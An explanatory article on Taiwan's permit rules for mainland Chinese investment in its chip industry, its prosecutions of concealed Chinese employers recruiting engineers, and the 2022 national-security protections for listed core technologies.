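# Taiwan's screening of Chinese investment and talent recruitment in its chip industry

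## How Taiwan came to screen Chinese capital, up to the 2020 rules

Taiwan applies stricter investment rules to mainland China than to the rest of the world. A Chinese company needs a government permit before it buys into a Taiwanese business or opens one of its own. So does a company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands, if Chinese investors own or control enough of it. The rules cover industries from textiles to harbours, but some of the sharpest arguments over them have been about semiconductors. Taiwan later began bringing criminal cases against Chinese firms that hire engineers through concealed offices, and adopted a national security law on trade secrets.

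Chip production has three stages, often handled by separate companies. Design firms work out the circuit, fabrication plants build it in layers on silicon discs called wafers, and packaging and testing firms cut the wafer into individual chips, enclose them and check that they work. Taiwan is strong at every stage. *A guide for investment in Taiwan* (2014), a PwC handbook for mainland companies, credited Taiwanese firms with 70% of the world's contract fabrication and 25% of its chip design. Those shares are old, but the industry has kept growing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which supplies advanced chips to Nvidia and Apple, had revenue of NT$3.81 trillion (roughly US$120 billion) in 2025, nearly a third more than in 2024, according to Taipei Times.

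Sheng Linghai, an analyst at Gartner, said in Caixin Global's *Powertech Abandons Planned Stake Sale to Unigroup* (2017) that China could not supply its own chips and relied too heavily on outside suppliers, most of them Taiwanese. A stake in a Taiwanese firm gives a Chinese buyer a share in a working business and perhaps some insight into its technology. Hiring the firm's engineers is another way to gain that knowledge, since much of what makes a chip plant run well is in the heads of the people who run it. Chinese buyers have tried both. Reuters' *China's Tsinghua Unigroup taking $600 million stake in Taiwan chip firm Powertech* (2015) reported that Unigroup had also recently hired a veteran Taiwanese chip executive.

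### The permit and the list

Taiwan's basic law on dealings with China is the Cross-Strait Act. Article 73 requires mainland investors to get a permit before they invest, and Article 40-1 requires mainland businesses to get one before they open a branch or office in Taiwan and operate from it. The details are in a regulation, the Measures Governing Investment Permits to the People of the Mainland Area (the Investment Permit Measures). President Ma Ying-jeou's government used it to open Taiwan to direct Chinese investment for the first time on 30 June 2009. Before then, Chinese brands such as Tsingtao beer came in through agents or as ordinary foreign capital, according to *The Policy Adjustment of Strict Regulation on Mainland China Investments in Taiwan* (Chen, 2025).

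Other foreigners also need advance approval, but sectors are open to them by default. According to the law firm Lee and Li's Taiwan chapter in Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), they may enter any sector not on a Negative List, whose prohibitions include military nitroglycerin, while mainland investors may enter only the sectors on a Positive List. It is unclear how much longer mainland investors wait for approval. Chen gives an average of one to two months for them and about a week for other foreigners, but Lee and Li put the ordinary foreign review at six to eight weeks.

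Applications go to the Department of Investment Review, an office of the Ministry of Economic Affairs that was called the Investment Commission until 26 September 2023. The applicant's line of business must be on the Positive List. The ministry's checklist for mainland applicants, *大陸地區人民來臺投資申請應附文件檢核表*, also requires a third-area company, one from outside both Taiwan and mainland China, to submit a chart of its overseas ownership. The office gathers opinions from other ministries and sends the case to a review committee. Chen describes the committee as a body under a vice minister of economic affairs, with members from 17 ministries and agencies and two city governments, in which every member has to agree. The committee invites the security agencies when it thinks it needs them. The investor may bring in money, have the capital verified and register the company only after receiving the permit.

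A place on the list does not guarantee a permit. Officials may still refuse if the target has a monopoly or a dominant position, if the deal is politically, socially or culturally sensitive or affects national security, or if it would harm the economy or financial stability. Chambers notes that the office has wide discretion in interpreting these grounds and can attach conditions to a permit, such as a ban on technology transfer. An investor who is refused can appeal to the cabinet and then sue.

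The Positive List of March 2011, *大陸地區人民來臺投資業別項目* (2011), opened chip fabrication, packaging and testing, and the manufacture of chipmaking equipment to Chinese investors, all on the same conditions. Chinese investors could hold at most 10% of an existing company, or less than 50% of a new joint venture, and could not have control. They had to present a plan for industrial cooperation and pass a special review, at which they promised not to appoint managers, take more board seats than the other shareholders combined, or solicit proxy votes. By February 2014, the list in PwC's handbook no longer capped the size of a stake, but it still required the cooperation plan and special review and barred control. Simpler parts, such as discrete components and printed circuit boards, carried no special conditions.

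Neither version included chip design. Chen wrote in January 2025 that the sector had never opened to Chinese investment, and that the government had added no sectors since 2013.

### Tsinghua Unigroup's three bids

Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed technology group under Beijing's Tsinghua University, soon sought to invest under the looser terms. On 30 October 2015 it agreed to buy 25% of Powertech Technology, Taiwan's third-largest packaging and testing company, for NT$19.4 billion, as Huang and Chen (2015) reported. Within weeks, Fortune (2015) reported that the group had suspended further Taiwanese investments because of regulatory hurdles. But on 11 December, according to Taipei Times (2015), it agreed to buy 25% of Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), the second-largest, for NT$56.8 billion, and 25% of ChipMOS Technologies, the fourth-largest, for NT$11.9 billion. The three deals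 totalled about US$2.6 billion.

SPIL had its own reasons to accept Unigroup's offer. Its bigger rival, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE), was trying to take it over, and Unigroup was offering a premium of about 21% for new shares that would dilute ASE's holding and make Unigroup the largest shareholder. The bids formally complied with the rules, since a quarter of the shares is well short of a majority and, as China Business Review reported, Unigroup would follow the bar on control and supply a cooperation plan. But a quarter of the shares can give an investor considerable influence in a company whose other shareholders are scattered. The professors behind a petition that month against opening chip design to Chinese capital argued that even 10% might be enough to control a Taiwanese firm (Liu, in *Academics oppose Chinese capital in IC industry*, reported 143 signatures in two days).

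The Investment Commission decided to treat the three bids as one case. Its executive secretary, Emile Chang, pointed out that the targets together had 17.4% of the world packaging and testing market, almost as much as the leader, ASE, which had 18.6%. Chang said approval of all three was "very unlikely".

Regulators seem never to have formally ruled on the merits of the deals. The SPIL deal was put on hold in April 2016 to await the policy of the incoming president, Tsai Ing-wen. Tsai, who took office that May, had called such investment a "huge threat" to the chip industry. The SPIL and ChipMOS agreements ended in 2016, and Powertech dropped its own in January 2017, when a one-year deadline ran out. In November 2017 Unigroup settled for 30% of SPIL's subsidiary in Suzhou, China, for 1.03 billion yuan (US$155 million), according to *Tsinghua Unit Buys 30% Stake in Taiwan Semiconductor Subsidiary*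 (Feng, 2017).

This was a mixed result for the old system, because the bids failed but no fixed limit stopped them. The 2011 caps would have ruled out a 25% stake, but the 2014 list left the decision to officials, and a government friendlier to Beijing could have decided differently. Unigroup had at least applied openly, under its own name.

### The 2019 fine

Investors who skipped the permit faced a small penalty. Lee reported that in a 2016 case, Chinese investors used a Hong Kong firm to buy shares in Tatung, an electronics maker that also supplies the military, and paid the maximum legal fine of NT$600,000. The Hong Kong firm, Dragon Peak, was fined repeatedly from 2017 on but kept its stake.

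In April 2019 the legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million and left the minimum at NT$120,000. According to the official reasons in the Legislative Yuan's *臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例* (2019), the old maximum was too low to deter anyone, and officials should not routinely impose fines at the bottom of the new range. The same amendment lets minor offenders avoid a penalty if they correct the violation in time.

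The Financial Supervisory Commission, which oversees the stock market, then set a scale of fines for purchases of listed shares. Taipei Times reported rates of 2% of the sum invested for purchases above NT$10 million, 3% above NT$100 million and 4% above NT$300 million. At 4%, the fine reaches its NT$25 million ceiling on a purchase of NT$625 million. That maximum would be about 0.13% of the price of a deal the size of the Powertech stake, which is hardly a deterrent by itself. Officials' other powers probably matter more to a large buyer. They can suspend its voting and dividend rights, order it to sell, and fine it again until it does.

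### The amendment of 30 December 2020

Higher fines did not address Chinese investors who invested through foreign companies. The ministry could already act against some of them. In August 2020 it fined Claddagh Venture Investment, the British company that ran the shopping site Taobao Taiwan, after concluding that mainland investors controlled it. But the way ownership was calculated left a wide gap, and on 30 December 2020 the ministry closed much of it by changing Articles 3, 4 and 6 of the Investment Permit Measures. Chen, who interviewed six people with knowledge of the policy, concludes that Taiwan borrowed the approach from a 2018 US law that strengthened CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risk.

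Under Article 3, a third-area company counts as a mainland investor if mainland investors hold more than 30% of it, directly or indirectly, or control it. The 2020 rules changed how that stake is counted but kept the 30% threshold. Taipei Times (2020) gave the earlier threshold as 40%, but PwC's 2014 handbook already has 30%.

Suppose a Chinese firm owns 40% of company A in Singapore, A owns 60% of company B, also in Singapore, and B applies to invest in Taiwan. Under the old method, officials multiplied the stakes (0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24). B was 24% Chinese, below the 30% threshold, so it counted as an ordinary foreign investor unless mainland investors controlled it in some other way. Under the new method, officials judge each company separately. The Chinese firm owns more than 30% of A, so A is a mainland investor. A's entire 60% stake in B then counts as Chinese, so B is also a mainland investor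 and cannot invest in chip design.

Under the old calculation, an investor could reduce its counted share as far as it liked by adding companies to the chain. If B, with a Chinese share of 24%, owned 60% of a company C, the Chinese share of C came to 14.4%. Now the length of the chain makes no difference as long as every stake in it is over 30%.

However, the new method leaves out any link of 30% or less that carries no control. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' guidance on the test, *國外第三地區公司為陸資投資人認定標準釋例*, includes a shareholder with 65% of the applicant that adds nothing to the Chinese total, because mainland investors own only 20% of that shareholder and do not control it. The new method can therefore be more lenient than the old one. If a Chinese firm holds 10% of B directly and 25% of A, and A holds the other 90% of B, multiplication gives 32.5% and the layered count gives 10%. Lawyers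 at Lee, Tsai & Partners, writing in Conventus Law (2021), treat this as a practical possibility and explain what a mainland investor should do if the change turns it into a foreign one.

The control test is there to catch what the percentages miss. Mainland investors control a company if any of these is true:

- an agreement with other investors gives them more than half the votes;
- law or contract lets them direct its finances, operations and personnel;
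- they can appoint or remove most members of the board, or of another body that sets the company's direction;
- they command most of the votes on such a body;
- accounting standards would treat them as having control.

The reference to an "other body" is new. Su Chi-yen, the Investment Commission's spokesperson, told the Taipei Times that some companies' real decision-makers sat on an executive committee that was technically below the board and that the old test did not cover.

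Article 4 widened the definition of investment. A mainland investor now needs a permit to control an unlisted Taiwanese company by contract, even without owning any of it. A third-area company owned or controlled by mainland investors needs a permit to buy an unlisted company's business or property. *Chinese investments face new rules*, by Oung, gives Su's example of a Chinese buyer purchasing an entire research and development department, which the buyer could previously say was not an investment because no shares changed hands. Such a department may account for most of a chip company's value.

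Article 6, which had covered companies with ties to the Chinese military, now also covers companies in which Communist Party, government or other political bodies have invested. Under its wording, officials are to "restrict" such investors, and press reports and Lee and Li both treat this as a ban. Today a group under a state university, like Unigroup, would probably be rejected under this article before officials assessed its market share.

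The changes were not retroactive. A foreign investor reclassified as a mainland one could continue its approved business, but would face the new test the next time it wanted to raise capital. The test soon affected the Singaporean parent of ShopeePay, a payments company, which withdrew an application for a capital increase in January 2021 and filed again in March after deciding that it still counted as foreign.

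### What the permit system misses

The 2020 version of the Measures was still in force in January 2026, when Lee and Li set out the same thresholds and control test in Chambers. A June 2022 amendment to the Cross-Strait Act made people who lend their names to an unapproved mainland investor subject to the same fines as the investor (*臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*, 2022). Some critics wanted stricter rules, including the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group. In Taipei Times (2022), it called the definition of Chinese investment a "leaky faucet" and objected mainly to the 30% threshold.

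Approved Chinese investment has meanwhile fallen. Chen puts it at more than US$230 million in 2018, about US$97 million in 2019 and some US$29 million in 2023. The steepest early drop came before the amendment, when relations across the strait were already poor, so the amendment alone cannot explain the decline. The figures also cover only investors the government has recognised as Chinese.

That is a limitation, because the review begins with an application and depends a good deal on what the applicant discloses. In January 2015 a Cayman Islands company, Availink, presented itself as ordinary foreign capital and bought the set-top-box chip business of Taiwan's Sunplus Technology for NT$330 million. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 114年度上易字第899號* (2025) found that the person behind Availink ran a Beijing company and wanted to do chip design in Taiwan, which mainland firms may not do.

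Other companies never apply for approval. The Mainland Affairs Council, which handles China policy, said in Taipei Times (2021) that a growing number of Chinese businesses were recruiting talent in Taiwan through third-party companies, with local help, and that others were "borrowing" Taiwanese licences. A firm that wants engineers can rent an office, register it under a local name and start hiring, without buying a share in an existing chip company. The Department of Investment Review may never learn of it unless someone reports it.

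## Prosecuting hidden Chinese employers since 2020

In 2020 the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, which investigates national security and economic crime, set up a task force to find hidden Chinese employers. It relies mainly on Article 40-1 of the Cross-Strait Act, which bars Chinese companies from doing business in Taiwan without a permit. The requirement covers business activities of any kind, as Taipei Times noted in May 2026, and prosecutors apply it to recruiting engineers, paying them and giving them work. A Chinese company that opens an unapproved design office in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, therefore breaks the law even if its engineers never take files from their former employers.

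Article 40-1 restricts what Chinese companies do in Taiwan. It does not stop a Taiwanese engineer from moving to Shanghai on their own initiative to work for a chip company, although taking a former employer's trade secrets would be a crime under other laws.

In the spring of 2021, the Ministry of Labor told job websites to remove listings for posts in China, citing Articles 34 and 35 of the Cross-Strait Act, according to AmCham Taiwan's *The Rundown* (2021). The order stepped up enforcement of existing law, according to The Diplomat's *As Drought Worsens Chip Shortage, Taiwan Fights Brain Drain to China* (2021). Fines can reach NT$5 million if the job involves semiconductors, 公視新聞's *MOL Bars Taiwan Job Banks from Posting Job Openings in China* reported. FTV News reported that one job bank took down nearly 3,000 listings, that listings for jobs in Hong Kong stayed up, and that Taiwanese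 headhunters face similar limits. These restrictions do little to stop employers from contacting former colleagues directly.

### Heavier penalties from 2022

Until 2022, running an unapproved Chinese business, such as a secret laboratory, carried at most a year in prison and a fine of NT$150,000 (about US$5,000). The maximum fine for unapproved investment, such as secretly buying shares, was far higher, at NT$25 million.

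The legislature amended the Cross-Strait Act and the National Security Act on 20 May 2022, according to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations*. Under Article 93-2 of the Cross-Strait Act, operating a business without approval now carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to NT$15 million (about US$470,000). Anyone who lends their name to such a business faces the same penalty, while anyone who lends their name to an unapproved investor risks only an administrative fine under Article 93-1.

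Article 40-1 now also covers third-area companies in which mainland businesses have invested. A Shanghai firm's subsidiary in Samoa, for example, needs its own permit to do business in Taiwan, so prosecutors should no longer have to prove that the Shanghai firm was really the one operating there.

### How the companies hid

Much of what is public about the campaign comes from *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs*, Kinling Lo's September 2026 investigation for the news organisation Rest of World. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) gives a detailed summary. Cheng Lun Huang, a senior supervising prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Rest of World that companies usually avoid looking Chinese on paper by registering as a foreign entity from somewhere else or putting a non-Chinese person's name on the filing.

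One of the first prominent cases, in 2021, concerned Bitmain, a Beijing company that designs chips for mining cryptocurrency. It allegedly worked through two Taiwanese companies, IC Link and WiseCore. SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion* describes IC Link as a direct recruiting operation that prompted the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek to warn about aggressive hiring. It also reports that a Chinese company used WiseCore to place orders with TSMC and draw on Taiwanese expertise from a distance.

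Blue Ocean Smart System allegedly hid its ownership from its staff. In the spring of 2020 it hired a chip designer in Hsinchu for an AI chip project at US$120,000 a year, roughly double the industry average in Taiwan. The designer thought the company was American, but the others in the weekly meetings, who received the code and chip designs, were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021, alleging that the company was a front for a Nanjing firm whose Chinese name differed by one character. Indictments followed in 2022.

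Other companies allegedly posed as foreign investors. According to prosecutors, the networking equipment maker Gongjin Electronics first applied openly and was refused over alleged ties to the Chinese military. They say it then returned through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese national as its representative, while its operating money still came from China. In March 2025, the Bureau accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of using a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like ordinary foreign investment, and then recruiting through it, heise's *Taiwan* reported. The accusation was not an indictment.

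According to Taipei Times, prosecutors said in January 2025 that Naura, which makes chip production equipment, had sold and maintained equipment in Taiwan illegally since 2016 and had operated a front company under a Taiwanese citizen's name since 2019. They said Naura had moved 26 engineers from its Taiwan office to the front company by 2023 and had funded it through what Naura called "agency fees". Prosecutors also accused Canaan Creative, which designs cryptocurrency mining chips, of using a citizen's name in a similar way.

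The best-known conviction involves the smartphone maker Xiaomi. Prosecutors alleged that in 2019 one of its co-founders directed two former executives to set up a separate phone chip business in Taiwan. It recruited more than two dozen engineers, and Xiaomi's Beijing subsidiary paid for the research and salaries. A court convicted both former executives of illegal business operations in 2024. The case against another phone maker, OnePlus, has not produced a conviction. A court document that surfaced in November 2025 showed an arrest warrant for its founder, Pete Lau, over a software research operation that had allegedly run since 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers. Prosecutors charged two Taiwanese citizens with operating it for Lau.

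Some of the arrangements that led to charges in 2026 were far less elaborate:

- **Novosense (charged in May).** Kidder Shen, East Asia sales director of this Suzhou chip designer, rented an office in Taipei and allegedly hired four former colleagues from Texas Instruments for sales and customer service, as Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan* and Taipei Times reported.
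- **Circuit Fabology (charged in August).** Two managers of this equipment maker from Hefei, 芯碁微電子 in Chinese, allegedly ran an unapproved base in Taoyuan and recruited people with electronics backgrounds, according to 沈 (2026), in *大陸半導體科技廠來台設點...還非法挖角 2高階主管遭起訴*.
- **An unregistered office in Taipei (charged on 1 October).** Prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison for a man who allegedly operated it for a Chinese semiconductor firm (Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026)).
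- **Macmic (charged in November).** A vice president of this Jiangsu chipmaker, 宏微科技 in Chinese, allegedly ran a front company in Taiwan for 16 years. Prosecutors charged the vice president, the vice president's spouse and the company, as SET News (2026), in *助中企非法設分公司！挖角半導體供應鏈人才*, reported.
- **Wayon (charged in November).** A woman surnamed Yang allegedly served as the nominal head of a front company for this Shanghai maker of power chips, and helped it recruit engineers.

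The Wayon case shows how little a front can cost. Yang allegedly received nearly NT$100,000 (about US$3,000) a month, or some NT$1.5 million over 16 months. *中企來台違法私設公司、挖角人才 檢方求刑1年4月以上* (陳, 2026) reports that Wayon's own website gave the address of its Taiwan base, so the company cannot have been very worried about discovery. Prosecutors asked for at least 16 months in prison. Both this request and the one of 1 October exceed the one-year maximum that applied before 2022.

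The sentences courts have actually imposed are less clear. 自由時報's *台灣歷時6年追查中國秘密晶片實驗室 外媒驚曝揪出166起非法滲透公司* (2026) described the penalties in the convictions as up to three years in prison and fines from NT$120,000 to nearly NT$25 million. These figures almost exactly match the legal limits, which are three years in prison for unapproved operation and fines of NT$120,000 to NT$25 million for unapproved investment. They probably describe what the law allows rather than a typical sentence.

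### The sweeps

The Bureau often raids several companies at once and announces the results together. *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (Cheng and Grimes, 2022) describes raids that followed within days of the 2022 amendments. The March 2025 sweep, which included SMIC, involved 180 officers, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. Later that year, investigators searched Goertek, an Apple supplier, and the data centre company VNET, Space Daily reported. Wccftech's *Taiwan Is Now Investigating Over A Dozen China-Based Companies* counts at least 16 firms, probably in the same operation, since it also lists Goertek. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* also gives the figures for the summer of 2026.

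| Sweep | Firms | Sites searched | People questioned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of May 2022 | 10 | – | – | Cheng and Grimes |
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 | Fidelity |
| Later in 2025 | at least 16 | – | – | Wccftech |
| 13 July to 4 August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 | Edwards |

Not all of these firms are chip companies. The 2026 group included the chip designer Goke Microelectronics, a carbon fibre company and the battery maker CosMX. The Ministry of Economic Affairs revoked CosMX's permit for a representative office. In another round, the Bureau accused eight companies, including the Apple supplier Luxshare and the surveillance camera maker Dahua, according to BTW Media's *Taiwan accuses Chinese enterprises of poaching and filching*. The number of firms in a sweep is therefore a poor measure of how many hidden chip laboratories Taiwan has found. The firms counted are also only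 suspects, and prosecutors had not yet charged anyone when Space Daily reported on the 2025 searches.

### What the case numbers show

The Bureau gave Rest of World totals it had never published. Over six years, it completed investigations of 166 technology cases involving allegedly concealed ties to China and closed 67 investigations of trade secret theft linked to China. More investigations were under way. Rest of World found public court records for 36 of the 166 cases. All 36 had ended in convictions for operating without approval, and 33 involved companies doing research and development or chip design.

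All 36 cases in the sample ended in conviction, but this is not a conviction rate. Taiwanese cases enter the public record only when a court gives judgment, so the sample leaves out cases that prosecutors dropped and those still awaiting trial. The published totals also don't show how many of the 166 investigations led to charges. The court records show that at least 36 of the 166 cases, or 22%, led to a conviction. The real number is probably higher, because the Hsinchu prosecutors' office alone has brought charges in around 60 cases involving nearly 190 people.

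That office prosecutes roughly 70% of its cases of illegal Chinese operation, but only about 20% of its trade secret cases. According to Cheng Lun Huang, this is because it is usually clear whether a company has the approvals it needs, whereas "the threshold for proving a trade secrets violation is much higher." To prove theft, prosecutors must show what information someone took and that it was a protected secret. For unlicensed operation, they must show who was behind the business and that it had no permit. This makes the offence practical to prosecute, but a conviction does not establish that technology left Taiwan, since a court can convict a hidden employer without hearing any evidence of that.

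Accounts also differ on how the campaign developed. According to the Rest of World investigation, it peaked in 2021, when the Bureau raided 100 companies. But in April 2022 a senior Bureau official gave much lower figures for raids. Taipei Times reported probes into about 100 companies, in addition to seven firms prosecuted since the start of 2021 and 27 that investigators had raided or whose owners they had questioned. Slashdot's *Taiwan's Spy Catchers Hunt Chinese Poachers of Chip Talent*, quoting the Reuters report, includes the 27 in the 100. By either count, the Bureau had raided at most a few dozen companies by then.

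The most likely explanation is that 100 was the number of companies under investigation, and someone later mistook it for the number raided. A Bureau investigator told AFP in 2025, in the report that Space Daily carried, that there were "around 25 to 30" such investigations every year. Over six years that comes to 150 to 180, which fits the total of 166, so the supposed peak of 100 raids in a single year is doubtful.

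### Poaching or ordinary hiring

In 2022 Ma Xiaoguang, spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that Taiwan's raids had political motives and that its ruling party was "smearing and intimidating" mainland companies. The permit rule is political in that it singles out mainland companies, which Taiwan openly says it does for security reasons. But courts can check whether a company had a permit, and they have convicted the defendants in dozens of cases.

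VeriSilicon, a Shanghai chip design company, is one of the few companies to have responded publicly. After a raid on its Taiwan subsidiary in 2022, its founder, Wayne Dai, told Chinese media that the subsidiary had only ever handled sales and had no engineers or chip-testing equipment. If true, this is a good defense against the charge of poaching engineers but a weaker one against a charge of operating without a license, because sales are also a business activity. The Novosense indictment, for example, concerns an office that handled sales and customer service.

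Hui He, who leads research on China's semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, objected more broadly, telling Rest of World that Chinese firms had recruited in Taiwan, as they had in South Korea and the United States, to obtain products and reach customers, and that "they were all abiding by market principles". Western and Taiwanese chip companies also hire locally in China. Even a very high salary offer is not illegal in itself. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, said that Chinese offers were often five times a Taiwanese salary, and had heard of some at ten times. These are one industry veteran's impressions, and the Blue Ocean engineer got only about double.

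Unlike ordinary employers, these companies hid who they were, so the Blue Ocean engineer could not weigh the risks of working for a Chinese company. But some of the secrecy follows from Taiwan's own rules. *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Poaching Chip Talent* notes that operating legally is so difficult because chip design is closed to mainland investors, so a Chinese design firm that wants a team in Taiwan has no permit to apply for. A more honest application would probably not have helped most of the companies in the 36 judgments. Hui He is right that much of this is normal commercial hiring, but it is also illegal, as the prosecutors say, and the real disagreement is over whether Taiwan should keep the sector closed.

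Vincent Huang, a Taipei lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned by the Bureau, said some engineers struggled to prove they had no way of checking who funded their employer. Their claim seems fair, since the Bureau itself describes shell companies and local hiring agencies designed to hide the source of funding. Charges appear to fall mainly on organisers. Hsinchu's cases average about three defendants each, while the alleged operations of Naura, Xiaomi and OnePlus each employed at least two dozen engineers. Still, a summons from national security investigators is serious for someone who thought they had joined an American start-up. The engineer from Blue Ocean later turned down another small design company because little information about it was available.

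### Whether recruitment has slowed

Hui He thinks poaching has slowed over the last three to five years, partly because of tighter rules in Taiwan and the United States, and partly because China has a growing supply of its own chip engineers. But in April 2026 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, warned that China was still using "indirect channels" to poach talent and acquire technology.

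The enforcement figures do not show whether illegal hiring is rising or falling. More firms in a sweep could mean more illegal hiring or just more searches, and the Investigation Bureau has not released enough detail to tell which. Prosecutions also come years after the alleged conduct begins. Macmic's alleged front company operated for 16 years before the indictment, and Naura's alleged violations began in 2016. Novosense, a fairly recent arrival, allegedly hired its four staff in 2022, four years before prosecutors brought charges. Because of this delay, the courts could still be hearing cases about earlier hiring today even if Chinese companies had largely stopped recruiting in Taiwan in 2024.

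## Protecting listed chip technologies since 2022

Prosecutors can use the permit offence against a hidden Chinese employer regardless of what its engineers know, but it does not cover a TSMC employee who photographs process documents and sends them to a company with no office in Taiwan. Until December 2023, such theft fell under the Trade Secrets Act, which treats a chip process like any other trade secret. The Act carries up to five years in prison for ordinary theft. The range is one to ten years if the thief meant to use the secret abroad, so even someone who took TSMC's newest process to a foreign competitor could in principle have received a one-year sentence.

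Legislators thought existing protections were too weak for technology that much of the economy depends on. The May 2022 amendments to the National Security Act provided for a government list of national core key technologies and made stealing trade secrets in them a national security crime. According to Lee and Li, the amendments aim to protect the competitiveness of Taiwan's high-tech industries more fully.

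### What prosecutors must prove

Under Article 3 of the National Security Act, prosecutors have to establish four things:

1. The information is a trade secret. It is not generally known in the field, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.
2. It belongs to a technology on the list.
3. The accused did something the Act forbids: obtained the secret by theft, deception, unauthorised copying or other improper means; copied, used or leaked it beyond what they were authorised to do; kept or hid it after the owner told them to delete it; or knowingly took or used a secret that someone else had misused in one of these ways.
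4. The accused acted for an outside power, or intended to use the secret outside Taiwan.

Economic espionage means acting for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, or for a body that one of them set up or controls. A person who has no such sponsor but intends to use the secret abroad commits the lesser offence of extraterritorial use. The Act makes no exception for friendly countries.

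| Offence | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a Chinese business without approval | up to 3 years | up to NT$15 million |
| Ordinary trade secret theft for use abroad | 1 to 10 years | NT$3 million to NT$50 million |
| Extraterritorial use of a listed technology's secrets | 3 to 10 years | NT$5 million to NT$50 million |
| Economic espionage | 5 to 12 years | NT$5 million to NT$100 million |

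The maximum prison term therefore rose only from ten years to twelve. The minimum changed more, from one year to three or five.

Article 8 lets a court impose the fine only in addition to a prison term, although Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* presents it as an alternative. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the gain. A company also faces a fine if one of its staff commits the crime in the course of their work, unless its representative did everything possible to prevent it. Offenders who turn themselves in or confess can get a lighter sentence.

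Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) explain in *TAIWAN Trends and Developments* that attempts are also crimes because a completed theft could do extremely serious damage. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone abroad received the secret, but they must still prove that it was a trade secret. That difficulty keeps the Hsinchu office's prosecution rate for such cases at about 20%. Under the new offences, which carry heavier sentences, prosecutors must also prove that the technology is listed and that there is a foreign connection, so these cases are no easier to win.

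The specialised Intellectual Property and Commercial Court hears these cases first. Prosecutors can place people involved in an investigation under a confidentiality order, and breaking one carries up to five years in prison. Without this protection, a company may hesitate to report a theft because the investigation could spread the secret further. When the amendments passed, the Taipei Times reported doubts from two legislators. Chiu Hsien-chih thought a dedicated tribunal might conflict with the principle that courts do not assign cases to specific judges. Chiang Yung-chang said prosecutors sometimes deferred prosecution or allowed plea bargains in economic espionage cases because large companies were hard to deal with.

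### How a technology gets on the list

A technology qualifies only if its leak abroad would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also meet one of two conditions. Either Taiwan needs to control it because of international agreements, defence or the protection of critical infrastructure, or it could give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry. The second condition can cover commercial processes with no military use.

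The National Science and Technology Council, the government's research policy body, runs the procedure for listing technologies. One of its offices follows technical developments and proposes entries, and a review committee decides on them. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, then announces the result and sends it to the legislature for the record. The council must review the list regularly.

Taiwan's government published the first list, of 22 technologies, on 5 December 2023. The new offences took effect only then, more than 18 months after the legislature had passed them. The small Taiwan Statebuilding Party had publicly complained about the delay. The list covered defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security. Its main chip entry was manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below (smaller numbers denote newer generations of chipmaking). Chuang and Lin's *Taiwan to ban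 22 national core key technologies from illegal outflow* also includes the special gases, chemicals and equipment involved. The list also covered heterogeneous integration, a form of advanced packaging that combines different chips in one unit. It left out older processes such as 28 nanometres, so only the Trade Secrets Act still protected secrets from those production lines.

Chung reported that a second list was due in March or April 2024, but it came on 31 December. It added ten technologies in space, quantum technology, energy and semiconductors. According to Mao and colleagues, one was chip design for AI computing. Taiwan had never opened chip design to mainland investors, and the listing also gave the trade secrets of its AI chip designers the stronger criminal protection.

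Liao, Jen and colleagues (2026) report in *TAIWAN Trends and Developments* that the Executive Yuan expanded the list to 42 items on 13 February 2026. On 11 November the council announced a draft that would add four technologies, bringing the total to 46, and change six. SET News reported that the revision covers semiconductors, AI, space, defence, drones and biotechnology, and that the council expected to finish its review and adopt the list by the end of the year. Epoch Times Taiwan named low-orbit satellite communications as one of the additions. The draft does not appear to have been finalised by early December, which would leave the 42-item list in force.

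The list has nearly doubled in a little over two years. In 2022 Chang Chi-lu, an opposition legislator, urged caution in defining "core" technologies, to balance security against industrial development. With each new entry, more people could face a minimum prison sentence of three or five years, and the listing can also affect where they may travel.

### Permission to visit China

An amendment to Article 9 of the Cross-Strait Act, in force since April 2023, covers people who work on a listed technology with more than a set level of government funding, or who did so in the past three years. They need permission to visit or pass through mainland China. A committee from the Ministry of the Interior, the National Security Bureau, the Ministry of Justice, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies decides on applications. Taipei Times reported that going without permission carries a fine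 of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about US$65,000 to US$325,000). Organisations that work on core technologies and get more than half of their funding from the government must also give the authorities a list of staff with access to sensitive technology.

The rule took effect about eight months before there was a list, so it can have had little effect at first. The funding condition still limits its reach, because an engineer whose employer pays for all its own research does not need this permission, however advanced the work.

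Yang Chung-hsin, a civil servant, argued in a 2022 Taipei Times opinion article that the amendments were necessary but could backfire. Yang warned that companies might turn down government projects because they would gain little and have to accept restrictions on their staff. A company that expected the government to list its technology might also move its investment abroad first. Yang overstated the travel rule by calling it a three-year ban, since people can apply for permission to travel. But companies can avoid the rule by refusing public money, which gives them a reason to do so. That reason is stronger if the committee often rejects applications or takes a long time to decide them.

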